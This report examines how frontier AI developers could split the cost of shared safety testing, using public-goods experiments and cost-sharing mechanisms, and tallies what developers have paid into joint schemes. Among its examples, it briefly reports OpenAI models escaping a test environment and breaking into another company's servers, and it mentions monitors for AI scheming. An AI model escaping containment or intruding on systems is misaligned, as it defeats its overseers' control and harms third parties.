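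Fehr and Gächter's experiment, in Zurich in 1996, involved 112 students in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. A giver therefore lost 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, while the group as a whole got back 1.6. Some students kept the same three partners throughout, and others joined a new random group every round.

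The students also played ten rounds in which, after seeing what the others had given, they could pay to punish someone by reducing their earnings. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. If all the players were purely selfish, none would pay to punish, so the option should have made no difference. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

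| Groups | Without punishment, all rounds | Without, last round | With punishment, all rounds | With, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the stable groups, 82.5% of students gave everything they had in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same students gave nothing in the last round without it. Students punished most heavily those who had given furthest below the average. Punishment was expensive at first and left groups worse off than without it. From the fourth round onwards, the stable groups earned more with punishment than without it, and by the last round they earned about 20% more.

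Two later studies help explain when cooperation lasts. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline in contributions to people who will give if others do but want to give slightly less than the others, which lowers the average each round. Nikiforakis let people who had been punished retaliate, and contributions then fell about as fast as they did without punishment.

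A funding threshold could give each developer a reason to contribute. Suppose a biology trial costs $1.9 million, is worth $1 million to each of six developers and cannot go ahead on a smaller budget. No developer would pay for it alone. But if each pledges about $0.32 million, to be refunded if the total falls short, any developer that withdraws its pledge loses the trial. Each therefore does better by keeping its promise, provided the other five keep theirs. If nobody else has pledged, however, a single pledge achieves nothing, so all six may wait for others to go first. A threshold suits a trial better than a general fund, which can always do something useful with a smaller sum.

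### From students to companies

Companies have some advantages over the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Fehr and Gächter prevented the students from building a reputation and told them when the game would end. Frontier developers know who paid last year, can talk to each other and have no agreed final round. Even without punishment, students who stayed in the same group gave about twice as much as those who kept changing groups.

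Fehr and Gächter's 1999 working paper links punishment to people's anger at free riders. A company that answers to a board and investors probably wouldn't spend money to punish a rival out of anger. Its means of punishment are also limited. Members could shut a non-payer out of a confidential evaluation suite or an incident database, but the excluded company could retaliate by withholding its own reports. Nikiforakis's result suggests that the risk of retaliation is serious.

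Repeated dealings also work only if companies care enough about the years ahead. In the example of the $20 million fund, each developer pays its own b. If everyone goes back to the $6 million outcome for good once somebody stops paying, F would gain about $1.8 million in the first year by stopping, since the others' payments would still leave $18 million in the fund. After that it would be about $0.4 million a year worse off, so the losses would take more than four years to cancel out the gain. That is a long time in an industry where some people expect a few years to decide who leads. F might well stop paying, especially if it doubts that it will still be at the frontier.

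### Reasons to pay anyway

Some benefits of paying go only to the company that pays. Olson called these selective incentives, and they can greatly increase what a company gives. If each dollar A gives brings it 50 cents of private advantage, A's voluntary payment doubles to $12 million. At 70 cents, A would fund the whole $20 million.

One such advantage is influence over the standard. A developer that helps build a test can make sure it suits its own models and methods, and may be ready for it before its rivals. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar point about powerful states, which might supply the world with safety standards that mainly serve their own interests. Influence therefore gives a developer good reason to pay for a test but little reason to make it demanding. The other developers would have reason to distrust a suite that A had paid for alone, even if they could use it for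 free.

Reputation is another reason to fund safety work. A company that sells to hospitals or governments may win business by being known for it. This motive favours projects that outsiders can easily see and understand. A new evaluation suite with the company's name on it would probably earn more credit than the dull work of replacing leaked questions.

Developers may also pay in the hope of avoiding regulation. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most measures to manage AI risk were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some of them into law. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and leaves open the possibility of turning the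 steps into law later. A company that wants to keep such arrangements voluntary has a reason to make them work.

Companies can free-ride on efforts to avoid regulation, just as they can on the fund itself. If shared testing persuades a government not to legislate, companies that paid nothing escape the law along with those that paid, so each would still prefer that others bore the cost. The threat of regulation gives a company a stronger private reason to pay if the government treats payers and non-payers differently, for example by accepting membership of a joint testing scheme as evidence of compliance.

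## What rules can divide the cost?

Developers that agree to share a cost must still decide how much each will pay. A good rule would pass four tests. First, it would raise exactly what the work costs. Second, it would fund the work up to the point where another dollar would bring the developers less than a dollar of combined benefit. Third, it would give no developer a reason to lie about how much it benefits. Fourth, it would leave no developer worse off than if it paid nothing and went without the joint work. If the work is published, developers that stay out can benefit from it without paying, so a voluntary scheme has to meet at least the fourth test.

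The right amount to spend depends on whose benefit is counted. *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out that regulators, business customers and the public gain from good tests without paying for them. In the earlier example, the best total for the six developers was $20 million, the sum of their b's. If everyone else had a combined b of 10, the best total would be $30 million, and a rule that charged by benefit would bill governments for the extra $10 million.

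### Why no rule passes all four tests

Suppose three developers are considering a project that costs $1.8 million. It is worth $1.2 million to A, $0.5 million to B and $0.3 million to C, or $2 million in all, so it should go ahead. But each developer is the only one who knows what the project is worth to it. The rule therefore has to rely on the values they report, and it funds the project whenever those values total at least the cost.

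The project would still go ahead if B reported any value of $0.3 million or more. B's charge must therefore be the same for all those reports, or B would choose the one with the lowest charge. A developer that truly values the project at $0.3 million would be worse off paying more than that, so the charge can't exceed $0.3 million. By the same reasoning, A can pay at most $1 million and C at most $0.1 million. The three charges total at most $1.4 million, which is $0.4 million less than the project costs.

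Green and Laffont's *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (1977) studied the rules that reward honesty and fund the right projects. The payments under these rules generally don't add up to the cost, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains, citing later work by Green and Laffont. Moulin and Shenker's *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs* (2001) proved a similar result for services that can turn users away. For these services, no rule that rewards honesty can always both cover the cost exactly and serve the right set of users.

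Economists have tried to get around this by weakening one of the tests. In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet required only that honesty be each participant's best choice on average, given what they expect the others to report. Their rule collects exactly the project's cost and funds the right amount. But some participants would prefer to leave once they know how much the project is worth to them, so the rule works only where taking part is compulsory. Mailath and Postlewaite proved in 1990 that if taking part is voluntary and everyone must agree, the chance of funding a project falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that all could gain.

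The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses this result to explain why English villages enclosed their fields and drained their marshes much earlier than French ones, arguably because only the French villages needed unanimity. Frontier developers face a milder version of the problem because there are few of them, but they still have to choose which test their rule will fail.

### Equal shares and shares by size

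The simplest rule is to split the bill equally. It requires no information about anyone's benefit, so no developer can gain by misreporting its own. In the example of the $20 million fund, each of the six developers would pay $3.33 million. But to E and F, the two that benefit least, that fund is worth only $2.4 million more than the $6 million fund that A would pay for alone, so each would lose about $0.9 million by joining. E and F would lose from an equal split whatever the size of the fund.

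Somebody also has to set the total, and a majority vote does this surprisingly well. A developer that pays a sixth of every dollar wants a fund of six times its b, which is $36 million for A, $24 million for B, $18 million for C and D, and $12 million for E and F. The vote would settle on $18 million, which costs the six only about $0.1 million a year compared with the ideal. No developer would gain by voting against its real preference. The vote comes this close to the ideal partly by luck, because the middle developers, C and D, have a b close to the average. If A's b were 30, the best total would be $44 million, but the vote would still produce $18 million.

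Charging by size eases the burden on small developers, provided nobody can manipulate the measure of size. Revenue is the easiest measure to check because listed companies publish audited accounts. But if the fee were based on total revenue, a company that sells advertising, cloud services and AI would pay for all three. If it were based on AI revenue alone, the company could book part of a bundled subscription under another heading. Revenue also understates the size of a developer that gives its models away or keeps its best ones for internal use.

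Capital spending is a rough guide to how much computing power a company is building. But if developers split the cost in proportion to capital spending, one that rents its computers would pay little, because it records the rent as an operating cost. The landlord would pay for capacity that its rivals use. A developer could cut its bill by moving a data centre into a separate company and leasing it back.

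Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the basis for dividing the cost that is most closely related to what the model can do, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. A developer could lower its count by leaving out failed experiments, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or shifting computing from training to use, so that the model works longer on each answer. A charge on compute also makes training slightly more expensive, which people who want slower progress would see as an advantage.

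None of these bases measures how much a developer benefits. If F earned 40% of the six developers' revenue, it would pay $8 million towards the $20 million fund and get $2.4 million of extra benefit.

The European Union already uses a formula of this kind. Under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, the European Commission charges very large platforms and search engines an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them (General Court, *TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025). Each service's share rises with its number of active users. The rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, cap a provider's total at 0.05% of its worldwide net income. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, so the formula now covers an AI product.

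Meta complained that under the cap, loss-making companies pay nothing even if they have many users, as Cyprus Mail's *Meta challenges supervisory fee for EU online content rules* (2024) reports. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* notes that the cap could raise other providers' fees. If a loss-making company had a third of all users, the other companies would pay 50% more than if fees were split by user numbers alone. Profit is therefore a poor basis for fees in an industry where fast-growing companies often lose money.

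User numbers have also been disputed. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had adopted its counting method in the wrong legal form (SCL, *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees*, 2025). By March 2026 Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat had brought further cases over the use of group-wide profits and user counts (MLex, *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee*, 2026). This fee is required by statute, whereas a voluntary fund that used a disputed formula would probably lose members instead of being taken to court.

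### Charging by benefit

Lindahl shares, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, charge each participant according to what one more dollar of spending is worth to it. When the six developers' fund is at $20 million, another dollar is worth 30 cents to A, so A pays 30% of the total, or $6 million. Each of the others likewise pays a share equal to its own b. This is the split described earlier, which raises the right amount and leaves all six better off.

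The fund's weakness is that it relies on the developers to report their own b's. If A reported zero and the others were honest, the fund would shrink to $14 million. A would lose about $2.1 million of benefit but save $6 million. The others have the same incentive. Samuelson wrote in 1954 that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Because each developer pays exactly what it reports, reporting is the same as giving voluntarily, and the six end up at $6 million, as they did under voluntary giving.

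A fund could estimate how much each developer benefits instead of asking developers to report it. A virology test is more useful to a developer whose models are good at biology than to a developer that makes only image generators, and a developer that releases ten models a year uses a test more often than one that releases two. These estimates are rough, but a developer can't change them just by reporting a different benefit.

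### Suites that contain other suites

Developers' needs often overlap without being the same. Suppose C needs a basic evaluation suite that costs $0.6 million, B needs a $1.2 million suite that contains C's, and A needs a $3 million suite that contains both. Building all three separately would cost $4.8 million, but the developers could share A's suite for $3 million.

Airports have the same problem with runways, since a runway long enough for large aircraft also serves small ones. *Combinatorial Cost Sharing*, by Dobzinski and Ovadia, describes the solution. All users split the cost of the length that the smallest needs, then all except the smallest split the cost of the next stretch, and so on. The table applies this rule to the three suites.

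| Part of the suite | Cost ($M) | C pays | B pays | A pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tests, which all three need | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Additional tests for A and B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Additional tests for A alone | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

These payments equal the Shapley value, a general formula for dividing joint costs. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) showed this for airport landing charges. Under the formula, each developer pays the average amount it would add to the cost if the developers joined one at a time, taken over every possible order. C adds $0.6 million if it joins first and nothing otherwise. It comes first in a third of the orders, so it pays $0.2 million.

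Under Shapley shares, no developer pays more than its own suite would cost, and no pair could save money by leaving. B and C, for example, pay $0.7 million between them but would need $1.2 million to build B's suite. An equal split would charge C $1 million for tests it could build for $0.6 million. Existing members' Shapley shares also fall when another developer joins, which gives them a financial reason to admit newcomers. If a fourth developer needed only the basic tests, C's share would fall from $0.2 million to $0.15 million, and A and B would also save $50,000 each.

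The rule still depends on what developers say they need. If the suite is published, B can claim to need only the basic tests, save $0.3 million and use the other tests for free. The owner of a confidential suite can prevent this by giving each developer only the parts it has paid for.

When developers can be excluded, the Shapley value can be used to build a rule under which no developer, or group of developers acting together, can gain by lying about how much it values access. The rule in Moulin and Shenker's *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (1996) starts by offering everyone access at their Shapley shares. Any developer whose reported value is below its share drops out, the shares rise for the rest, and the process repeats until all who remain are willing to pay. The payments always cover the cost exactly, and no developer pays more than the value it reported.

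However, the rule can reject a project that is worth more than it costs. In the earlier example, all three developers need the $1.8 million project in full. The first offer is $0.6 million each, so B and C drop out. A would then have to pay the whole $1.8 million for something worth $1.2 million to it, so it drops out too. The project isn't built, although it was worth $2 million in total.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose six developers want a suite that costs $400,000, the estimated price of the Virology Capabilities Test. If its value to them is just under $400,000, $200,000, $133,000, $100,000, $80,000 and $67,000, they drop out one after another, starting with the one that values it least. Together they give up almost $1 million of benefit to avoid a $400,000 bill. By Moulin and Shenker's formula, no set of values produces a bigger loss for six developers and one indivisible suite.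 They also proved that, among comparable rules that cover the cost and resist collusion, the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case loss.

### Paying for honesty

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 showed that a rule could get people to reveal what a public good was worth to them, which most economists before 1970 had thought impossible. Clarke's pivotal mechanism starts with fixed shares of the cost and adds a charge for any participant whose report changes the decision. The charge equals the loss that the change causes to the others.

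On the $1.8 million project, with fixed shares of $0.6 million, A gains $0.6 million, B loses $0.1 million and C loses $0.3 million. The sum is positive, so the project goes ahead. Without A, B and C would have turned it down, because together they lose $0.4 million. A therefore pays an extra $0.4 million and keeps a net gain of $0.2 million. B and C pay nothing extra because neither one's report changed the decision.

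No single developer gains by lying. If C stopped the project by reporting that it was worth nothing, A and B would lose a combined gain of $0.5 million, so C would pay a $0.5 million charge to avoid a $0.3 million loss. A can't reduce its extra charge by lying, because the charge depends only on what B and C report.

The rule funds the right projects and rewards honesty, but it collects $2.2 million for a project that costs $1.8 million. The three can't simply take the surplus back. If they split it equally, B would have a reason to report $0.4 million instead of $0.5 million, because the project would still go ahead, A's extra charge would rise to $0.5 million, and B's third of that charge would rise from about $133,000 to $167,000. The $0.4 million surplus has to go to something none of the three cares about, which leaves the group $0.2 million worse off than if they had never considered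 the project.

B and C lose $0.1 million and $0.3 million even when everyone is honest, so they would rather stay out. They could also get around the rule by colluding. If both reported that the project was worth nothing, it would not go ahead, and neither would owe a charge because the other's report alone would have been enough to stop it.

A different version of the rule keeps B and C in the project. Each developer pays the cost of the project minus what the others say it is worth to them. A pays $1 million, B $0.3 million and C $0.1 million, the limits worked out above, and each comes out $0.2 million ahead. An outside backer, such as a foundation, must then supply the missing $0.4 million. The backer is also easy to exploit, because B could report a value of $1.2 million without changing its own payment. That would reduce A's payment to $0.3 million and C's to nothing, and triple the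 backer's bill to $1.2 million. Moulin and Shenker find that their version of the rule always allows one participant to reduce what others pay by exaggerating, at no cost to itself.

### Pledges, refunds and bonuses

A simpler approach is the refundable pledge towards a target, as in the earlier example of the biology trial. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates two reasons for not contributing: the fear of wasting money on a project that will fail, and the hope that it will succeed without your contribution. A refund addresses the fear. The organiser can remove the hope by requiring everyone to sign before the project goes ahead. Even then, they may all wait for others to sign first.

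Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a payment to those who signed if the project fails. Suppose an organiser offers this contract to six developers for the $1.9 million trial, which is again worth $1 million to each of them. If all six sign, each pays $0.35 million. If anyone refuses, the organiser pays $20,000 to each developer that signed. A developer that expects the other five to sign gains $0.65 million by signing and nothing by refusing. If it expects somebody to refuse, it can sign and collect $20,000. Signing is better in both cases, so all six sign and the organiser never has to pay the $20,000. The organiser earns $0.2 million for taking the risk, and Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to reduce that margin.

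The contract works only if all six developers must sign. If five signatures were enough, each developer would hope to be the one that didn't have to sign or pay. But the threat to cancel the trial if anyone refuses may not be believable. If one developer refused, the other five could still buy a trial worth $5 million to them for $0.38 million each, so a developer that foresees this will refuse.

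The organiser must also know roughly what the project is worth to each developer. If it were worth only $300,000 to one of them, that developer would refuse and the organiser would owe the other five $100,000. Tabarrok considers a case in which values are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum. With a large group, an organiser who sets the most profitable terms gets the good produced only half the time, even if it costs nothing to make. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* also doubts that the contracts can raise much money where it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. Identifying them is less of an obstacle with six companies whose products are public than with thousands of strangers.

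Laboratory tests are encouraging. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) gave groups of ten students two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. The project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own figure. Everyone could see the pledges as they came in. If a project failed, students got their pledges back, and in some versions they also received a bonus of 20% of their pledge.

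| Terms if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund and bonus on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund and bonus on pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Without bonuses, projects that started slowly usually failed, because students who saw little cooperation early were less likely to pledge later. When all pledges earned a bonus, many students waited until the last seconds, and some projects narrowly missed the target. The bonus for early pledges avoided much of this and cost less, although the difference in success between the two bonuses could be due to chance.

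In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok reviews this work and presents refund bonuses as a challenge to Samuelson's view that no decentralised pricing system can set the right level of a public good. The experiment supports a more modest conclusion, because a third of the projects failed even under the best terms, although every project was worth more than it cost. The students also had only a few dollars at stake and no commercial rivalry outside the laboratory.

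### Seed money and matching funds

A donor can make a target easier to reach by paying part of it first. List and Lucking-Riley (2002) cite fundraising experts who recommend starting with 20% to 40% of the target already in hand. If a foundation gave a third of the $1.9 million for the biology trial, each of the six developers would need to pledge about $0.21 million instead of $0.32 million.

For a fund without a target, a matching grant raises more than a lump sum of the same size. If a donor gave the six developers' fund $14 million outright, A would stop paying and the fund would total $14 million. If the donor instead promised to add $2.33 for every dollar A gave, A would keep giving $6 million, because each dollar would buy $3.33 of testing. The donor would still spend $14 million, but the fund would reach $20 million.

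The other five developers could finance the match themselves. If they divided the $14 million in proportion to their b's, B would pay $4 million, C and D $3 million each, and E and F $2 million each. These payments equal their Lindahl shares, and each of the five would still prefer the other four to cover its part. If the match rate depended on A's benefit, A would also have a reason to understate that benefit to get a more generous match.

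### Shutting out non-payers

If developers that don't pay are excluded from all the benefits, they are no longer tempted to wait. Signing Tabarrok's contract is then the best choice, however many signatures the organiser needs.

It is hard for an owner selling access to a confidential suite to set a price that covers the cost. For the $1.8 million project, all three developers would pay a fee of $0.3 million, raising $0.9 million. At $0.5 million, only A and B would pay, raising $1 million, and at $1.2 million, only A would pay. No single fee covers the cost. Charging A $1.1 million, B $0.45 million and C $0.25 million would cover it, but the owner would have to know how much the project was worth to each of them.

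Exclusion also leaves the excluded developer's models untested. Suppose six developers plan to split a $400,000 suite equally, at about $67,000 each, but one of them values it at only $50,000 and leaves. The other five now pay $80,000 each, because the suite costs the same to build for five as for six. They also face any risk from a rival that has skipped the tests. Letting the sixth developer in for $50,000 would make everyone better off, but the others would ask for discounts too once they heard about it.

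Members could avoid this by giving everyone the tests and reserving other benefits for those who pay, such as votes on what to build next or early access to new questions. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race (2026)* proposes a stronger incentive. An intermediary would arrange deals in which AI companies pool computing power and data, and would charge a fee large enough to cover the added risk of catastrophe from faster progress. A company that tried to bypass the intermediary would risk losing future deals. This threat works in the paper because its model assumes that pooled resources are worth far more than the fee and that direct deals are costly to arrange. A testing fund alone has nothing as valuable to withhold, and if it also arranged such deals, it would speed up the AI development that makes testing urgent.

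### Which rule suits which tool

The table compares the rules on the four tests.

| Rule | Covers the bill? | Funds the right amount? | Rewards honesty? | Leaves nobody worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, total set by vote | Yes | Close, if the middle member is near the average | Yes | No |
| Shares by revenue, capital spending or compute | Yes, unless caps get in the way | Only if somebody sets the total well | No, developers can shift the base | No |
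| Lindahl shares | Yes | Only if reports are honest | No | Yes |
| Shapley shares with exclusion | Yes | No, it can lose good projects | Yes | Yes |
| Clarke's pivotal mechanism | No, it can collect too much | Yes | Yes, unless developers collude | No |
| Clarke's rule with an outside backer | Only with the backer's money | Yes | Yes, unless developers collude | Yes |
| Pledges with refunds | Yes, if they reach the target | Sometimes | No | Yes |
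| Dominant assurance contract | Yes, if enough developers sign | Only if the organiser can judge values | Mostly | Yes |
| Matching funds | Only with the matcher's money | Yes, at the right rate | No, if reports set the rate | Yes |

Shapley shares suit a confidential evaluation suite, since the owner can open it one part at a time and the rule rewards members for admitting others. If a developer drops out, a donor or government could pay its share so its models still get tested. No developer can be excluded from a published suite, so developers are more likely to pay before it exists than after. Pledges with refunds suit that case, perhaps with a bonus for early signers. Replacing old questions costs far less, and an equal split is probably good enough at $17,000 a year per developer.

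An incident database needs reports more than money. If members shut out a developer that won't pay, they also lose its reports, which may hurt them more than losing the fee. It makes more sense to charge every developer the same low fee and require reports as the condition of access. Members could also earn a discount for each useful report, but someone would have to judge which reports were useful, or developers would send in trivial ones.

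Red-teamers' hours are close to a private good, so each developer should pay for the hours it uses. Only the cost of keeping the team together is joint. If that cost were $600,000 a year and each week of work added $20,000, six developers could each pay $100,000 plus $20,000 for every week they used. A developer that booked ten weeks would pay $300,000. Most developers would want the team just before a release, so the team could charge more at busy times or let developers trade bookings.

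## What have AI developers paid for together so far?

Developers seem to have chosen the simplest rule, which is to split costs equally. Their main joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, appears to charge each member $500,000 a year. Some have also paid into two grant programmes, given away code or tested a rival's models. The known cash payments are tiny beside these companies' revenues, but the public records leave out much of what each company contributes.

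### The Frontier Model Forum's members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. Its executive director named the same six members in testimony to the US Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). In November, all of them except Meta supplied statements for the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, but the Forum announced no change of membership.

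To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, have review processes that can delay a release, and support outside research and evaluations. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, new members commit to funding its safety work for at least three years. This makes it harder for a company to join, benefit and stop paying after a year, although the published criteria include no penalty for leaving early.

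The capability test is fairly loose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer less than a year behind the leaders can qualify. Capability alone probably doesn't explain why xAI, which makes the Grok models, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not members.

Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025, but not what each member paid. A copy of the Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024, on the filings website Siviq, shows exactly $2 million in dues and $500,000 still owed to the Forum at year end. The fee is probably $500,000 per member, since that would produce $2 million from the four founders and $3 million from six members. If so, Anthropic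 pays as much as Amazon, and each appoints one director. An equal split can drive away the members that benefit least, but $500,000 would be a small expense for any of the six.

In its first year the Frontier Model Forum spent $1.03 million, only about half its income. About $402,000 went on pay, $202,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising, and it made no grants. It had hired its executive director in October 2023 and its next employee in March 2024, so it could hardly have run a large programme. Administration took between 35% and 42% of spending in fiscal 2024 and 2025, which is high for a grant-maker but less unusual for a small office that mostly holds meetings and writes guidance. The Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, has no newer accounts.

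### Where the AI Safety Fund's money went

In October 2023, the Forum announced the AI Safety Fund, which pools money for outside researchers. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) puts the fund at more than $10 million, and the Forum now calls it a $12 million initiative in its annual report. The four founding companies contributed, as did four philanthropic backers: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

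Neither organisation's accounts of the fund separate company money from philanthropic money. The companies' average contribution would have been $3 million if they had paid the whole $12 million, or $1.5 million if the philanthropists had paid half. Without the split, outsiders can't judge whether the philanthropists added to what the companies would have given or replaced some of it.

The Meridian Institute, a US nonprofit, ran the fund at first. It invited researchers to apply for the opening round and awarded $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. The grants were limited to research on deployed versions of models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024). This limit makes outside research easier to arrange because researchers don't need access to an unreleased model. But it also meant that the fund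 could not pay for testing models before their release, which is when developers most need it.

The second round began with open calls in late 2024. In June 2025, before any awards had been made, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. That November, the Forum chose 11 recipients from over 100 proposals and awarded them more than $5.2 million, an average of about $473,000 each. Applicants had waited roughly a year, a long time given that models can master a new biology benchmark within months.

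At least five of the 11 projects listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* are evaluations, benchmarks or comparisons of people working with and without AI. For instance, SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois is evaluating the cybersecurity risk from agents that can operate a computer. Other grants went to monitoring and detection tools, such as Apollo Research's monitors for scheming.

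The fund's best-known product so far is the Virology Capabilities Test. The fund also paid Nemesys Insights to write about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, arranged by the steps an attacker would have to take. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that the prompts were complete but would stay unpublished until a review had considered whether they could help an attacker. The Forum's annual report, which covers awards made that November, still describes them as forthcoming. Other developers save nothing if the owner of a test cannot safely share it with them, so the cost of such a project includes a secure way to give them access.

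The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations. The difference may be money the Forum gave directly to projects, as it did for the biology trial. The Forum's annual report had already given the same figure, so there is little sign of large new grants in the first half of 2026. The two rounds leave at most $2.8 million of the $12 million, before running costs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the rest will go to narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

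The change of manager made the fund less independent. Meridian had no models of its own to protect, whereas the fund's current manager is overseen by representatives of the companies whose models the grantees study. The second round's topics don't suggest that the Forum avoided awkward subjects. But the calls for proposals went out while Meridian managed the fund, so the way the remaining money is spent will better show what the Forum chooses when it controls the whole process.

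### A larger fund run by a government

Developers have given more to the Alignment Project, a programme that they don't control. The UK AI Security Institute runs it to fund research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million. In early 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. Each grant can be up to £1 million.

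Quinn's *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI* reports that OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, or $7.5 million by GovConExec's account. That is one and a half times the Forum's total reported revenue for fiscal 2024 and 2025. Microsoft joined at the same time. Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic had backed the project from the start, and their contribution included computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The other supporters are governments, research funders and philanthropies, including Schmidt Sciences, which also gave to the AI Safety Fund. Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* names Google or Meta as a supporter.

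OpenAI may have preferred this programme because public money added to its own contribution, or because a gift to a government scheme earns more goodwill than dues to a trade body. Much of the research is also meant to make future models safe, whereas a shared evaluation suite tests the model a developer has now. Most of the £27 million therefore does not help pay for testing, although it does show that developers will pay into a shared fund.

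### Payment in code, staff and tests

In December 2024, MLCommons released the first version of its AILuminate safety test suite, with more than 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm. Staff from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies worked on it with academics and civil society groups. The companies pay membership fees to MLCommons, but AILuminate's total cost and each company's share of it do not appear to be public. Much of the contribution was probably the time people spent writing and checking the test.

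The Open Secure AI Alliance began on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's servers. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first week or so. Its members include banks, chipmakers and security companies, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined by 4 August.

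The alliance's members announced contributions of code. Microsoft gave PyRIT, a toolkit for automated red-teaming, and three other projects. Amazon gave a language for writing access rules and a toolkit for building agents. These tools are useful to anyone who builds or tests an agent, but Microsoft had already made PyRIT free to use in 2024, so donating it gave other developers little they did not already have. A donor's real cost is the staff time needed to keep the code working as models change, and it is too early to know who will pay for that.

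OpenAI and Anthropic traded safety evaluations in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes. Each company looked for faults using tests the other had not designed, an advantage that a single shared suite cannot offer.

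An exchange like this limits free riding between the two partners, because a company that tests nothing can expect no test in return. It also needs no fund or agreed price. But it is hard to extend to more developers. Two developers have to carry out two sets of tests, while six would have to carry out 30 if each tested the other five. Rivalry can also interfere. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, which bar customers from using the model to build competing products. Anthropic said that OpenAI could still have access for safety tests.

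### Are some developers free riding?

The table shows which developers have contributed to the four schemes with clear lists of supporters.

| Scheme | Developers that contribute | Major developers known to be outside | What they have given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI, DeepSeek | $3M in fiscal 2025, probably $0.5M each |
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek | Part of $12M, split unpublished |
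| Alignment Project | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek | £5.6M from OpenAI; other companies' shares unpublished |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Amazon, Microsoft | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (August 2026) | Code |

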